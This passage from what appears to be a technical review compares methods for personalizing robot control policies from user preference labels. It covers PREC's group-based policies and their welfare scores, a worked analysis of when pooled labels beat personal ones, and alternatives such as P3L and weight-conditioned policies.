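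The researchers measured welfare by scoring each group's policy with the true weights of the users it served. They defined egalitarian welfare as the average over the worst-off 30% of users, here nine people. With unaltered labels, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures for all four robots. It beat a single policy trained on pooled labels, a more robust version of that policy, separate policies for each user, and two methods that share one reward model but add a learned description of each user. The pattern largely held with altered labels. The paper shows this comparison only as a graph, so the size of PREC's lead is hard to state. The researchers also had to rewrite three of the competing methods to work with good and bad labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original versions.

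The table gives PREC's own scores, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups.

| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |

Users labelled a clip good only if it scored above 0.5, so these numbers also have an absolute meaning. On Ant, the average score fell below that mark, and the worst-off users got only a third of it. PREC can therefore have the best score in a comparison and still leave many users with a robot whose behaviour they would label bad. Better grouping might not help them if the policies weren't good enough at controlling Ant.

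The shared encoder accounted for much of PREC's performance. Replacing it with an ordinary network lowered utilitarian welfare on Hopper from 0.766 to 0.643, while removing the 5% weight for other groups' labels lowered it only to 0.747. On Walker2d, removing that weight had a larger effect on the worst-off users, whose score fell from 0.481 to 0.364.

### Why a group's policy can beat a personal one

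A policy trained partly on other people's labels can suit a user better than one trained only on hers, because a personal policy is tailored to an estimate of her preferences, and that estimate is poor when she has given few labels.

Suppose the robot has to estimate one number about her, such as how much she values a steady posture. Each label gives a noisy reading with variance s², and she supplies n labels. The expected squared error of an estimate from her labels alone is s²/n. If m similar users pool their labels, and her true value differs from the group's average by d, the error becomes

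s²/(mn) + d².

Pooling reduces the noise but adds an error that more labels can't remove, because her preferences differ slightly from the others'. With s = 1, n = 50, m = 10 and d = 0.1, the error is 0.020 using her own labels and 0.012 using the group's, so pooling is better for her. With 500 labels per person, the errors are 0.002 and about 0.010, so her own labels are better. Noisier labels increase s², so pooling remains better up to a larger number of labels per person. This assumes that mistakes are random, as in RoDiF's tests with reversed labels.

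Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Hopper when they varied the number of labels per user. PREC did substantially better than separate policies with 10 to 50 labels, but separate policies had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare with 500. Labeling 500 clips would take a lot of patience, although a robot used every day might collect that many labels over a year.

The same test weakens the claim that PREC is best for neglected users. With few labels, the single pooled policy had the highest or nearly the highest egalitarian welfare on Hopper, perhaps because it had learned a compromise that nobody strongly disliked, like policy B in the earlier table. The pooled policy's egalitarian welfare dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user, which the researchers attribute to increasingly conflicting labels.

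### Users who fit no group

All of these users were programs whose preferences were fixed mixtures of three measurable qualities. The robots worked from exact states instead of camera images, and they walked or ran instead of handling objects. For a robot arm that learns from images, PREC would need an encoder that captures how the gripper holds a cup. Like VOTP's encoder, it wouldn't learn from users' labels.

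PREC also assigns every user to a group, even if she fits none of them well. Suppose one group's reward gives each of her labels a typical probability of 0.55, and another's gives each 0.50, the same as chance. After 50 labels, the product of the first group's probabilities is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as large as the second's. PREC then calculates a 99% probability that she belongs to the first group, even though that group's reward barely predicts what she likes. A developer would have to check separately how well the assigned group's reward predicts her labels.

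Her preferences may also change, for instance if an injury makes her want a slower robot. Repeating the third step with new labels could move her to another group, if a suitable one exists. Moving her wouldn't help when two people in a household share a robot and disagree. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) names conflicting preferences among several users as a problem that future robots must address.

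*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes each user as a mixture instead of using fixed groups. Its method, P3L, subtracts the representation of the rejected rollout from that of the preferred one in every comparison, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets in her reward. In two simulations, 30 answers were enough to predict most of the choices made by users unlike any in the training data.

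However, P3L still trains a policy for each user, and accurate predictions did not always produce a useful policy. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted a robot arm to do one of four tasks, such as opening the microwave. When the training data recorded who had given each answer, P3L predicted 78% of users' choices, and its policies did the right task 66% of the time. Without that record, it predicted 72% of choices, but its policies succeeded in only 5% of attempts. Tien and colleagues found the same gap between prediction accuracy and policy success with their faulty rewards.

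### One policy with adjustable weights

A single policy can also serve different users if it takes their preferences as an input. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects in houses using camera images, with five objectives that included speed, exploration and safety. In each training episode, the policy received randomly drawn weights w as an input and was rewarded with the weighted sum w · r of the five objectives' separate rewards. A user in a hurry could then put all the weight on speed, and one with a sleeping child could favour safety, without retraining the policy.

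Users don't naturally think in weights, so Hwang and colleagues inferred them from demonstrations, comparisons or words. They measured how well the inferred weights matched experts' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions. Comparing two groups of two runs each worked best, reaching 0.94 after 25 answers. One demonstration gave 0.71, and ChatGPT reached at most 0.61 from an instruction. A score of 0.61 is a weak match, because equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.63 against a user who cared equally about two of them and not at all about the rest. When people judged the resulting behaviour, they preferred the run intended for a given scenario 65% of the time with the best method, compared with 50% by chance.

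This approach needs no groups, so it suits users with unusual mixtures of preferences. But users are limited to the objectives that designers choose, as with any fixed list of features. The method also assumes that preferences are constant and add up linearly. PREC learns its rewards from labels, so nobody has to list the objectives, but it offers only as many behaviours as it has groups.

*PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used adjustable weights to let a humanoid favour saving energy or resisting disturbances when getting up after a fall, both in simulation and on a real robot. The humanoid relied on body sensors instead of cameras, and its weights were not inferred from users' feedback. In simulation, it used 463 joules on average and succeeded 62% of the time with all the weight on saving energy, compared with 666 joules and 97% with all the weight on resisting disturbances.

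*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that preferences supplied as inputs are easy to inspect and reverse, but that a wrong one can become a safety issue when it affects how much force a robot applies. A manufacturer would therefore have to test a range of settings or limit which ones users may choose. With PREC and five groups, it would have to test only five policies.
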